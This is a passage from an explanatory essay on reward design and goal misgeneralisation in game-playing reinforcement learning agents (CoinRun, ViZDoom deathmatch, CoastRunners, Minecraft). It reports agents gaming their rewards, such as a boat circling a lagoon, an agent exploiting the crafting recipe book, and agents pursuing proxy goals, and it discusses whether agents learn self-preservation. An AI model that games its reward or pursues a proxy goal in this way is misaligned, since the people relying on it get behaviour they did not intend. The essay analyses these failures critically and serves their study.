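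Langosco and colleagues partly accept this, acknowledging that the link between states and reward is underspecified in CoinRun and the mazes because several rules fit the training levels equally well. In one maze, they trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and both rules fit the training levels.

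The shield experiment is harder to describe as a gap in the reward. Apples earned a reward even in the short episodes and shields never did, so the agent had some evidence about which of them mattered. But an agent that preferred shields too strongly lost very little reward, so there was little pressure to correct the preference until the episodes got longer.

| Experiment | Intended goal | What the agent pursued | Could training tell them apart? |
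|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | The right-hand end | No |
| Cheese maze | Reach the cheese | The top right corner | No |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Keys | Partly: only chests paid, but almost every key led to one |
| Shields | Eat apples and stay safe | Shields, even with no monsters | Partly: only apples paid, but monsters were nearly always there |
| Spheres | Visit spheres in the right order | The partner | Partly: the partner was right whenever it was there |

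Mechergui and Sreedharan check whether any optimal policy breaks the designer's expectations, and their test supports treating the two faults as separate. In CoinRun, every optimal policy reaches the coin in both the training levels and the test levels, so the reward passes in both. The failure appears only when a designer trains an agent on one set of levels and uses it on the other.

The two faults also need different remedies. If the reward function rewards an agent for running down the corridor and dying, training it on more corridors will not help. In CoinRun, adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere corrected the behaviour without any change to the reward. More training can have the same effect, as Shah and colleagues found with an agent rewarded for chopping down trees. The more trees were left, the faster they grew back. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all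 of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Because it kept learning, it eventually learned to leave some standing, which earned it more reward.

It seems most useful to keep separate names for the two faults but to treat the choice of training levels as part of specifying the goal. If the vest never moves during training, even a correct reward doesn't give the agent enough information to distinguish reaching the vest from reaching that location.

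### Recent work on training and generalisation

The experiments do not show how common goal misgeneralisation is, since researchers designed most of them to produce it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, expects the problem to shrink as AI systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. He points out that many examples involve very simple systems. He described the key-collecting strategy to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it because the game rewards opening chests.

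The 2% result in CoinRun supports Thorstad's point about variety. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because explaining a game's goal is different from having learned to play it by trial and error. Shah and colleagues also found a failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, where it had to ask the user for each number before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Despite its broad training, ten narrow examples had taught it to ask a question first. The mistake is trivial, though, and Thorstad claims that no known example comes close to the severity that arguments about catastrophic risk require.

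*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction between wrong goals and lost skills as a sensible way to describe behaviour, but does not base its method on it. It studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Better estimates should reduce both kinds of failure, even though they look different from outside, because the agent becomes less likely to choose a bad target or attempt one it cannot reach.

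The most direct attempt to fix this problem changes which levels an agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The usual one is to maximise average return over all levels. If the coin is out of place in one level in 100, an agent that always goes to the end of the level can still average about 9.9 out of 10, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may not correct this behaviour.

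The alternative is to train for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent earned. An agent that ignores the coin has a regret of 10 on the level where the coin has moved, however rare that level is, so it cannot come close to meeting this objective. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret.

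In grid worlds, agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned wrong goals. Existing methods that favour levels with high regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. Training on averages can also work, since the CoinRun agents learned the right goal when 2% of their levels distinguished it from the wrong one. Regret-based methods spare the designer from guessing how many such levels are enough, but someone still has to include them. If the vest is in the same room on every My Way Home map, searching for high regret will not reveal the problem.

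## Deathmatch and CoastRunners: pickups that pay every time

In My Way Home, taking the vest ends the episode, so the agent can earn its reward only once. A deathmatch continues until time runs out, and armour, medikits and ammunition may reappear after a player takes them. Designers often reward agents for collecting these items because a healthy, well-armed player wins more fights. The agent can then earn the same small reward repeatedly, and if the reward amounts are poorly chosen, it can earn more by collecting items than by winning.

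### Why designers reward more than kills

A Doom deathmatch score usually counts frags, which are kills minus suicides. An untrained agent seldom gets any. Lample and Chaplot explain in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that it has to find an enemy, aim and hit it with a slow rocket before it receives a reward. The delay before the reward also makes it hard to learn which actions helped, as with medikits in Health Gathering.

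Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, measured how much shaping helps. They trained a deep Q-network on ViZDoom's Deathmatch scenario, where a kill takes several shots, especially with the pistol the agent starts with. They tried three additions:

- a reward of 0.1 for each hit and each pickup
- forcing the agent to shoot, during training only, whenever an enemy was under the crosshair
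- separate networks for fighting and for moving around the map

Each addition raised the average score over five training runs, but only the combination of all three made a significant difference. Using two networks raised the average from below one to about three. The shaping reward alone raised the score only slightly, perhaps because an agent learns nothing about aiming from picking up a medikit. Kanervisto and colleagues did not test the rewards for hits and pickups separately, so either could account for the gain.

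### What the competition bots did

Most of the leading bots in the first Doom competitions used shaping rewards. *ViZDoom Competitions*, by the organisers Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018), describes two tracks. Track 1 used one map that the entrants knew in advance, with rocket launchers as the only weapon. Track 2 used unfamiliar maps with a range of weapons.

Lample and Chaplot's bot, Arnold, came second in both tracks in 2016. Its fighting network received rewards for kills and pickups, and penalties for suicides, losing health and shooting. Lample and Chaplot included the shooting penalty because an earlier version fired constantly, relying on enemies to walk into the line of fire. The bot still did this when the penalty was small, but never fired when it was large.

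Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agent could not reliably detect enemies. They trained the network to detect whether an enemy was on the screen as well as to choose actions, and its performance improved dramatically. An agent that can't detect when a shot is likely to hit can only shoot more or less often, so no penalty would have taught it to shoot at the right moment.

A single network also tended to stay in one area and wait for enemies, which players call camping. Arnold therefore had a second network for moving around when no enemy was in sight. It received rewards for picking up items and covering distance, and a penalty for walking on lava. In 15-minute tests on the known map, the second network raised items collected from 14 to 46 and lowered deaths from 36 to 25, but it also lowered kills from 167 to 138.

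Lample and Chaplot treat this as an improvement because the ratio of kills to deaths rose from 4.64 to 5.52. But the score on the competition's measure, kills minus suicides, dropped from 152 to 128. On a small map full of opponents, waiting for them may work better than collecting medikits. On unfamiliar maps, where the agent needed to find better weapons than its pistol, the navigation network raised kills from 32 to 43.

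The winner of Track 1 in 2016 was F1, which Wu and Tian (2017) describe in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*. They gave it +1 for a kill and −1 for a death, along with these shaping rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining health from a medikit | +0.04 per unit |
| Losing health | −0.05 per unit |
| Picking up ammunition | +0.15 per unit |
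| Losing ammunition | −0.04 per unit |
| Moving | +0.00009 per unit of distance |
| Barely moving | −0.03 per action |
| Being alive | −0.008 per action |

If a unit of ammunition is one rocket, picking up ten rockets and firing them all at a wall earns 1.1, slightly more than a kill. But an agent may never exploit a loophole that is obvious from the reward values. Wu and Tian's bots seldom picked up ammunition, even when they had run out. They could also get more by dying, since players respawn with a fresh supply.

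An agent that stood still for 26 decisions, or two to three seconds, was penalised as much as it would be for dying. Even so, a version trained only on a simple open map stayed in one place on the competition map and ambushed passing opponents. For training on the competition map, Wu and Tian required the agent to move 15 units, up from 8, to avoid the penalty, and the finished bot kept moving.

Wydmuch and colleagues recorded several other unplanned habits. In 2016, bots on the unfamiliar maps often circled one spot, waiting for targets. In 2017, certain wall textures made some bots fire madly at the walls. Bots also often killed themselves with their own rockets, and one, Ivomi, finished Track 1 in 2016 with 149 kills and 727 suicides.

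The scoring did not encourage suicides, since each one lost the player a frag. Wydmuch and colleagues attribute them to poor aim and a poor understanding of the surroundings. They did criticize the light penalty for ordinary deaths. In 2016, a player who died came back at once, and F1 won despite dying almost twice as often as Arnold. For 2017 they added a ten-second wait after each death to discourage reckless play.

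That wait probably decided the 2017 Track 1. The winner, Marvin, had no better than average accuracy, but it collected 354 medikits and 272 pieces of armour in 100 minutes of play. No other bot collected more than 216 medikits or 57 pieces of armour. Marvin died 213 times and spent about 36 minutes waiting to return, while the runner-up, Arnold2, died 291 times and waited 49 minutes. Arnold2 made 6.1 kills per minute of actual play to Marvin's 4.9, but Marvin won by 248 frags to 245. Collecting armour was a good way to win under these rules, but it would have worked less well in 2016.

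### The surplus in EnvPool's default weights

EnvPool's documentation lists a pair of default weights for each game variable that the library rewards, such as health or armour. When the variable rises, the reward is the rise times the first weight. When it falls, the rule is

reward = reward − change × second weight

The armour weights are 0.005 for gains and −0.001 for losses, and the signs are easy to misread. A loss of 100 points is a change of −100, so the rule subtracts (−100) × (−0.001) = 0.1. Losing armour is therefore penalised, but the penalty is only a fifth of the reward for gaining the same amount. An agent that gains 100 points and then loses them receives a net reward of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

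A kill is worth 1, so two and a half of these cycles match it. The same calculation for health and bullets gives:

| Variable | Per point gained | Per point lost | Net for gaining and losing 100 | Cycles that match a kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armour | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Health | +0.005 | −0.003 | +0.2 | 5 |
| Bullets | +0.0002 | −0.0001 | +0.01 | 100 |

Fighting earns slightly more reward than these figures show, because EnvPool also gives 0.003 per point of damage dealt and 0.01 per hit. Killing an opponent with 100 health earns about 1.31 in total, equal to 3.3 armour cycles.

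A green vest absorbs only a third of the damage a player takes, so an agent that uses up 100 points of armour also loses 200 points of health, which lowers its reward by 0.6. If it then finds eight medikits worth 25 points each, it gains 1.0 for healing. The full cycle yields 0.4 for health and 0.4 for armour, or 0.8 in total, so a little over one and a half cycles match the kill worth 1.31.

To keep earning this surplus, an agent would need a map where items reappear, since otherwise it soon runs out of vests. It would also need to take damage, because a vest adds nothing to full armour, but without dying too often. A death subtracts 0.75, which cancels the gain from nearly two armour cycles, and a suicide in a match against other players subtracts another 1.5. Episode length also limits the surplus. EnvPool's default limit is 525 steps of four tics, or one minute, and items that reappear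 in standard Doom take about 30 seconds to do so. An agent could therefore take the same vest two or three times at most.

Finally, the agent must fight badly enough to earn more from collecting than from killing. As a rough guide, Marvin picked up 2.7 pieces of armour a minute. If each had given 100 points and Marvin had lost all those points, it would have earned 1.1 a minute for armour under EnvPool's weights, compared with at least 3.15 for its kills. An agent that collected as fast as Marvin but killed less than once a minute would earn more from armour.

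Nobody appears to have reported an agent that farms armour this way. The weights would still be safer if gains and losses counted equally, because the rewards over each full cycle would then add up to zero, as in potential-based shaping without discounting. EnvPool's developers may have chosen a small penalty for losses so that agents would not avoid fights, but lowering the weight for both gains and losses would also do that.

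Under Wu and Tian's health weights, gaining and losing a health point reduces the agent's total reward by 0.01, so the agent can't profit from repeating the cycle. Another way to limit the problem is to make pickup rewards small compared with kill rewards. In *Gunner*, Sun and Zhang (2025) gave 10 for a kill, 0.4 for a medikit or armour and 0.5 for a weapon or ammunition. Their agent averaged 345 kills and 134 pickups in 15-minute deathmatches, so it earned at most 67 points per match from pickups, compared with 3,450 from kills.

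Designers can also let a search set the reward amounts and judge agents by something other than those rewards. *Sample Factory* (2020) trained groups of eight agents with rewards for kills and new weapons and penalties for dying or losing armour. Every five million frames, the system randomly changed the reward weights and other settings of the weaker agents. In one-on-one matches between the agents, it ranked them only by wins. It replaced any agent that won less than half as often as the best one with a copy of the best one.

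Under that system, an agent that got most of its reward from armour would lose its matches and be eliminated, however high its shaped return. The outcome still depends on the measure used to rank agents. Agents trained against the game's scripted opponents soon won every match, so the researchers ranked them by total kills instead. The best of these agents won 3 of 100 matches against the best agent trained against other learners, and lost 78.

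### The boat that kept circling

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a similar reward did produce an agent that ignored the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

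The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally cannot earn as high a score.

The boat could score again without losing anything first, whereas a Doom agent has to lose its armour before another vest is worth anything. Finishing the race would also have left the boat with no more targets to hit. Even if each lap of the lagoon earned few points, circling would outscore a normal race if the game went on long enough.

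OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to judge the agent's episodes, or training on many racing games to infer their usual goal. Demonstrations would probably have worked here, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. Human judgements are less certain to help, because people often approve of an action for what it leads to, and a system that learns from their approval may reward the action for its own sake.

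### When the reward treats a means as an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how much damage this kind of confusion can do. The agent receives 0 in the waiting state, −1 in the means state, because getting to the goal takes some effort, and a large reward, M, in the end state.

The agent can stay or move. If it tries to move from the waiting state, it reaches the means with a small probability, ε, and otherwise keeps waiting. From the means it can stay or go straight to the end. From the end it always returns to the waiting state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

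An agent that always moves spends an average of 1/ε steps waiting, one at the means and one at the end. Its average reward is

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 999/102, or about 9.8 per step. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer rewards the means with b instead of −1, to encourage the agent to get that far. Staying there earns b per step, and always moving earns (M + b)/(1/ε + 2). Staying is better when

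b > εM / (1 + ε)

With the same numbers, any b above 9.9 is enough. Rewarding the means at 1% of the reward for the end turns the worst policy into the best one. The end is worth a hundred times as much, but each visit requires about a hundred steps of waiting.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers a more general mistake. The value of a state is the total future reward an agent can expect from it, compared with earning the average at every step. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the end is one move away. A faulty reward *r̂* conflates the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a mixture of the true reward *r* and the value *V*:

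*r̂* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

Here β is the degree of conflation, from just above 0 to 1. By the theorem, for any minimum β above 0, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises a faulty reward with at least that β has a true average of −1, the worst possible. For a minimum of 0.1, the proof works whenever M is above 900 and ε is below 1/30.

With M = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the faulty reward is about 0 for waiting, 97 for the means and 999 for the end. Staying at the means now earns 97 per step, compared with 10.7 for always moving, even though the order of the rewards looks sensible and the end is still worth about ten times as much as the means. With the same M and ε, a β of just over 0.011 is enough to make staying the best policy.

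Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable. The agent cannot often return to high-reward states, and it can often return to other states with high value but well below-average reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect that real rewards will rarely fit their definition of conflation exactly. They offer the conditions as a guide to where similar trouble is likely.

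One of their cases is an agent that learned its reward from people. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, because getting there usually leads to good outcomes, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mistake. If people choose between single moves according to where those moves lead, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

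They also describe a simulated cyclist from 1998 that was rewarded for moving closer to its goal. It learned to ride around the goal at varying distances without arriving. Going back and forth can increase the total reward only if any penalty for moving away is smaller than the reward for moving closer, the same imbalance as in EnvPool's armour weights.

### A vest that ends the episode and one that comes back

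The two conditions apply differently to the two kinds of vest. If a vest ends the episode, the agent cannot collect it repeatedly as a means, so even a large reward for it creates no loop. If the vest is the goal, the first condition is met because the agent must start a new episode and cross the map before it can take the vest again.

The danger then comes from rewarding something just before the vest. Suppose a designer adds a small reward to My Way Home for every decision the agent spends beside the vest, which is worth 1 and takes 68 decisions to reach. If taking the vest immediately started a new episode, and nothing else ended one, the formula would give a threshold of 1/69, or about 0.014 per decision. Above that, the agent does best by standing beside the vest forever. Discounting at γ = 0.99 gave a similar threshold of 0.01.

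An armour vest in a deathmatch meets the second condition. It helps the agent win fights, adds nothing to the true score and reappears about every half minute. Reward weights like EnvPool's also give the agent a direct reward for picking it up, whereas the shields in the goal misgeneralisation experiment never earned a reward.

Whether deathmatch meets the first condition depends on the agent. Opponents respawn too, so a good player can make several kills a minute and collect armour between fights without giving up either reward. For a beginner, kills are rare. Designers add pickup rewards for that reason, so the risk is greatest when the shaping is most useful. An agent that settled on collecting might get too little practice at fighting to discover that fighting earns more reward.

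| Task | Intended goal | Can the agent repeat it? | Rewarded means | Can the agent repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state example | The end | Only after a long wait | The state before the end | Every step |
| CoastRunners | Finish the race | No | Hitting targets | Yes, three keep reappearing |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Complete the level | No | Top of the ladder | Every step |
| My Way Home with an added reward | Take the vest | Once per episode | Standing beside the vest | Every step |
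| Deathmatch | Kill opponents | Yes, if it fights well | Armour and health | Yes, if items reappear and it has lost some |

Judging from the table, a designer can make a reward for a means to the goal safer in two ways. The designer can give it only once per episode, as with a checkpoint that the boat can hit only once, or subtract the same amount when the agent loses what it gained. The second is usually better in deathmatch, because an agent with no armour left needs another vest.

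### Changing the weights after training

A designer who finds that a reward weights its terms badly normally has to change the weights and retrain the agent. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, built agents whose weights on ammunition, health and kills could be changed after training. Their bot, IntelAct, won Track 2 in 2016 with 256 frags to the runner-up's 164.

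For each possible action, the agent's network predicts how much its ammunition, health and kill count will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, the last of which is 3.66 seconds ahead. The agent multiplies the later predictions by a set of weights, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. This total takes the place of a single reward. Because training compares the predictions with what actually happened, the network's knowledge of the game remains useful if a designer changes the weights.

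The usual weights were 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills. Dosovitskiy and Koltun applied them after dividing ammunition by 7.5 and health by 30, so 15 rounds of ammunition or 60 points of health counted as much as one kill.

This scaling is easy to overlook. *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (2019), which extends the method, gives an example with weights of 0.5 on ammunition and 1 on health, and describes the agent as twice as interested in health. But with Dosovitskiy and Koltun's scaling, each round of ammunition would count twice as much as each point of health.

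Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained three versions of their agent in a maze full of monsters. One always had the usual weights. The other two had new random weights in every episode, one between 0 and 1, the other between −1 and 1. They then gave all three the same goals and measured the average number of kills per episode.

| Goal at test | Trained on the usual weights | Trained on weights from 0 to 1 | Trained on weights from −1 to 1 |
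|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mixture | 33.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| Kills only | 11.5 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Health only | 2.6 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Ammunition and health, no killing | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The agents trained on random weights did almost as well at the usual goal as the one trained for it, and they adapted better to most of the new goals. The kill counts for the last goal don't reflect a large difference in the agents' final health. The agent trained on weights from −1 to 1 avoided killing and finished with an average of 84 health. The one trained on the usual weights finished with an average of −2, so it generally avoided killing only because it died.

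All three agents made fewer kills when kills were their only goal than under the usual mixture of goals. The version trained on weights from 0 to 1 finished the kills-only episodes with an average of four rounds of ammunition, compared with 92 under the mixture. An agent that looks less than four seconds ahead has no reason to pick up ammunition it will need in ten seconds. The two agents trained on random weights also ended with less health when health was their only goal, with 78 and 70 points compared with 97 and 94 under the mixture. This was probably because they left too many monsters alive.

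These results are a good argument against telling designers to reward only the end. Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns an agent that finds the best policy over an unlimited future and so needs no extra reward for the means. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's agent cannot plan far enough ahead to learn what ammunition is for, so the weight on ammunition makes up for its short horizon. Designers could reasonably lower that weight for an agent that plans further ahead.

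The method also avoids one fault of EnvPool's weights. It predicts the net change in each quantity, so a point of health gained counts as much as a point lost, and an agent gets no credit for gaining and losing the same amount within the prediction period. The protection is weaker beyond 3.66 seconds, since the agent can pick up a medikit without considering the damage it will take later.

Adjustable weights make mistakes easier to correct, but the designer still has to choose the weights, watch what the agent does and decide whether it is what they wanted. A fixed set of weights also cannot express that a medikit matters more at 10 health than at 90. The agent can pursue only the quantities it predicts. If the CoastRunners agent had predicted only the number of targets it would hit, no positive weight on that number would have rewarded finishing the race. Its designers would first have had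 to measure progress around the course.

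## A Minecraft agent trained to survive, and one trained only to collect

Minecraft is a much larger game than *Doom*. Players dig up blocks, craft tools from them and build. In survival mode, they also have to cope with hunger, falls, lava and hostile monsters, and the threats change at night (*MineEvolve*, 2026). A small team in a research programme's winter 2024 cohort trained agents in this mode with three rewards. The first was for exploring and staying alive, the second was for progress towards an iron sword, and the third was only for collecting items.

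### The starting model

An agent that begins with random actions learns almost nothing in Minecraft, because chopping a single log takes 60 consecutive steps of holding down the attack button. The team therefore started from models that OpenAI had already trained for *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022).

Baker and colleagues first trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online gameplay video. They then trained it further on videos of players starting new worlds, and called the result the early-game model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, rewarding it for each item needed to make one. After 16.8 billion frames of practice, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its ten-minute episodes and a diamond one in 2.5%.

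Reinforcement learning can erase a skill before the agent gets any reward for it. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues penalised the agent when its action probabilities moved far from those of the imitation model. Without the penalty, the agent never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, but when the penalty was too large, it could not learn to pursue the reward. The survival team used a similar penalty to keep each new agent's behaviour close to its predecessor's.

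### What the survival reward pays for

The survival reward had five parts. At 20 steps a second, the rate Baker and colleagues used, each part is worth the following amount of time alive:

| Event | Reward | Time alive worth the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| One step alive | +0.0002 | 0.05 seconds |
| Entering a new patch of ground, four blocks by four | +2 | 8 minutes |
| Each point of damage | −2 | 8 minutes |
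| Finding a new biome, such as a desert or forest | +100 | 7 hours |
| Death | −300 | 21 hours |

The penalty for one death cancels the reward for staying alive for 1.5 million steps, but exploring just three biomes or 150 patches of ground earns the same amount. A player walking in a straight line enters a new patch about once a second, so it earns around 500 times as much from exploring as from staying alive. It can make up for a death by walking over new ground for two and a half minutes.

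Suppose one agent hides safely for a full Minecraft day, which lasts 20 minutes, and earns 4.8 points. Another walks over new ground for five minutes, then loses all 20 health points and dies. It earns about 600 points for the new ground, loses 40 for the damage and 300 for the death, and finishes with about 260. If survival is the goal, the first agent should score higher than the second.

The exploration rewards therefore drive the agent's behaviour, while the penalties for damage and death restrain it. The living reward, which is the main reward in Health Gathering, is so small here that removing it would change very little. The agent still has a reason to stay alive, mostly because dying incurs a penalty and ends its chance to earn exploration rewards.

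Curious agents can get stuck watching moving scenery. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a *Pokémon Red* agent that stayed in the first town watching flowers and water. Rewarding a Minecraft agent for reaching new ground avoids this problem, because each patch of ground counts as new only once.

The team reported that the trained agent travelled to unexplored areas, avoided monsters, drowning and falls, and behaved differently by day and by night. They considered it clearly better than the starting model at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters. They gave no survival times or death rates and did not train a version without the living reward, so although the agent may well have improved, we can't tell by how much or which part of the reward was responsible.

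They also described it as the first Minecraft agent fine-tuned explicitly for survival. It may be the first with survival as its overall goal, but *Auto MC Reward* (2024) had already used rewards written by a language model to train agents that avoided lava while looking for diamonds.

### Why agents seldom practise at night

Most monsters appear at night. An agent that dies at night usually restarts in daylight, so it gets very little of its practice during the dangerous hours.

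A simple model gives a rough size for the bias. Suppose day and night each last ten minutes, every run starts at dawn, and the agent never dies by day but survives an average of two minutes at night. It then spends about 17% of its training time at night instead of half. It survives a whole night in less than 1% of runs, so it has almost no experience of the hours before dawn.

To address this, the team started 70% of runs at a random time of night and the rest during the day. In the same model, this raises the share of training time spent at night to about 41%. The agent also gets practice at every hour of the night, including hours it would otherwise rarely survive to reach. The reward function stays the same, as it did when researchers moved the coin in a few CoinRun levels.

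However, an agent that starts in the dark has had no chance to gather food or build a shelter, so it can practise escaping from monsters but not preparing for them. It can learn to prepare only in runs that begin by day and continue past sunset.

The team's starting model probably had even less experience of the night. Baker and colleagues had trained it with reinforcement learning in episodes of 12,000 steps in fresh worlds, and night begins about 13,000 steps after dawn. If those worlds started at dawn, as new Minecraft worlds normally do, every episode ended before dark.

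Any rule that ends episodes early can hide part of a task in this way. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose episodes normally end when its torso drops too low. When researchers removed that rule, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to move on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule had kept this way of moving out of the training data. It was also useful, because it stopped the penalties collected while thrashing on the floor from making the good steps before the fall look worse.

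### The iron sword and the hidden goal

In the second experiment, the team tried to teach the early-game model to make an iron sword. They divided the task into five phases, each with rewards for different materials, and used the result of one phase as the starting point for the next. The agent made no meaningful progress. The team varied the penalty for departing from the old model, along with other settings, over several orders of magnitude, but the agent always either kept its old behaviour or wandered at random.

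They interpreted this as a sign of a mesa-optimizer, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) defines as a trained model that itself searches for good answers, for instance by planning. Such a model may have its own objective, which needs to agree with the training objective only on the training data. On this interpretation, the Minecraft model had acquired a goal during its earlier training and kept pursuing it despite the new rewards.

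There are simpler explanations than a hidden goal. The penalty for departing from the old model is part of what training minimises, so a large penalty trains the agent to keep its old behaviour. Under a small penalty, the agent can lose its old skills before it finds any new reward. Baker and colleagues had described both failures without supposing a hidden goal.

The agent may also have had far too little training. The team trained it for 10,000 ticks per phase in each of ten parallel copies of the game. If that was all the training, the five phases total 500,000 frames, and Baker and colleagues used more than 30,000 times as many. The agent may never have reached the later rewards, like the agents that never found the vest in My Way Home.

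The reward itself was also flawed. It subtracted 0.1 points for every tick and 50 for dying, so an agent lost as many points by living for 25 seconds as by dying. An agent that lived through 10,000 ticks without finding anything would lose 1,000 points, while one that died immediately would lose 50. If death ended the episode, an agent with little hope of finding the materials would do best to die at once, although the team believed that the penalties left no incentive for anything except the task. The team did not report that the agent did this, which also suggests that the new reward had hardly affected its behaviour.

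Other results are evidence against the idea that these models resist new rewards. The survival agent started from a closely related model, and the team reported that it did change. Exploring is much easier to reinforce, because a model that already walks around earns the reward from the first minute. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised an imitation-trained Minecraft agent's success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%.

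Dharna and colleagues describe a similar lack of progress with an ordinary cause. When Baker's group applied reinforcement learning directly to the broad imitation model, the agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the game had filled the crafting grid. The item then appeared in the inventory and the agent received the reward, but it could not use the item to make anything else. The researchers thought this was the main reason the agent failed to advance. The early-game model did not learn to do this, probably because it was already more likely to craft items properly.

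To argue that the agent has a hidden goal, the team would need to show it pursuing that goal flexibly. They could put the materials for the sword within easy reach, block the agent's usual route to the items it had previously collected, and see whether it found another way to get those items. An agent with only a strong habit would repeat the old actions even when they no longer worked.

### Does an agent learn to survive without a reward for it?

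A well-known argument in AI safety holds that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay alive, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is dead. The third experiment tested this argument in practice. The agent earned 1 point for common items such as dirt and sand, 5 for items such as coal and planks, and 25 for rare ones. It earned no points for eating, building a shelter or avoiding damage.

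The agent trained only to collect gathered both common and rare materials effectively, but it never learned to protect itself and kept dying from hunger and night-time attacks. The team concluded that the link between collecting and surviving was too indirect for the agent to learn, and that its starting model had not learned about food or shelter.

Their second point needs some qualification, because some of the necessary skills were present at an earlier stage. Baker and colleagues' broad imitation model ate berries and mushrooms, hunted animals and killed zombies at night. The later training for a diamond pickaxe may have weakened these skills, since ten-minute episodes gave the agent little reason to eat and probably none to prepare for the night.

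The discount factor is another explanation. Baker and colleagues used γ = 0.999, which at 20 steps a second halves the value of a reward for every 35 seconds of delay. Suppose the collecting agent used the same value and gathers one point a second. At nightfall it can spend 30 seconds building a shelter and then collect safely forever, or it can keep collecting in the open and die after two minutes.

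| Discount factor | Build a shelter first | Carry on and die after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 27 | 45 |
| 0.9999 | 471 | 107 |

At γ = 0.999, the agent gets a higher return by carrying on and dying than by building, unless death would otherwise come within about 40 seconds. Preparing at noon is even less worthwhile, because a death at nightfall, 7,000 steps later, has less than a thousandth of its full weight. The discount does not explain every death, since the agent still has a good reason to run from a zombie right in front of it.

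This limits how far the experiment bears on the general argument. An agent trained to maximise its total collection over a long life has a strong reason to survive, whereas one trained with a short horizon may have almost none. Even when survival is useful, an agent that learns by trial and error has to discover it by chance before training can reinforce it. The result is a fair objection to assuming that any reward will teach survival automatically, but we can infer much less from it about an agent that can plan ahead and already knows what food and shelter are for.

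Comparing the two agents also doesn't establish that a survival reward is necessary. The survival agent started most of its runs at night, while the collecting agent appears to have trained with the ordinary day–night cycle. The survival agent may have learned to avoid monsters because it met more of them. To separate the two causes, the team would have to train four agents, using each reward with and without the night starts, and compare how long they live.

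### More immediate rewards for survival

Agents can learn some of these habits by trial and error. In *Training an RL Agent for 2D Minecraft*, Vlasenko trained an agent on a simplified, turn-based version of the game. It learned to eat to restore its health and to save potions for when monsters surround it. The simplified game runs faster than the full one, which allows far more practice.

A designer can also reward the separate acts that keep an agent alive. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) does this in a similar game by writing each skill as a small program with its own reward. In one skill, the agent earns 1 point for sleeping until its energy is high. It can start only if it has eaten and drunk enough and no zombie or skeleton is nearby. Each condition refers to another skill, such as finding water or killing the zombie. The reward comes soon after the useful act, which avoids the long delay that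 makes a living reward slow to learn from. As with pickups in deathmatch, an agent that can earn the same point repeatedly may look for skeletons to kill when avoiding them would be safer.

Recent benchmarks labelled as survival tests do not necessarily measure survival. The Survival task in *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents an hour of game time to work through 22 milestones, from gathering wood to opening the portal to the game's final area. An agent that dies comes back to life, and its score is based on the highest milestone it has reached. It can lose time and equipment by dying, but its highest milestone never drops, so an agent that dies often can outscore one that stays alive and progresses more slowly.

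## HASARD: Doom tasks that count harm separately from reward

The Minecraft survival reward combined progress and harm in one total, so an agent could make up for a death by walking over new ground for two and a half minutes. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate total, the cost, within a limit. HASARD, a set of six ViZDoom tasks, gives agents both a reward and a cost.

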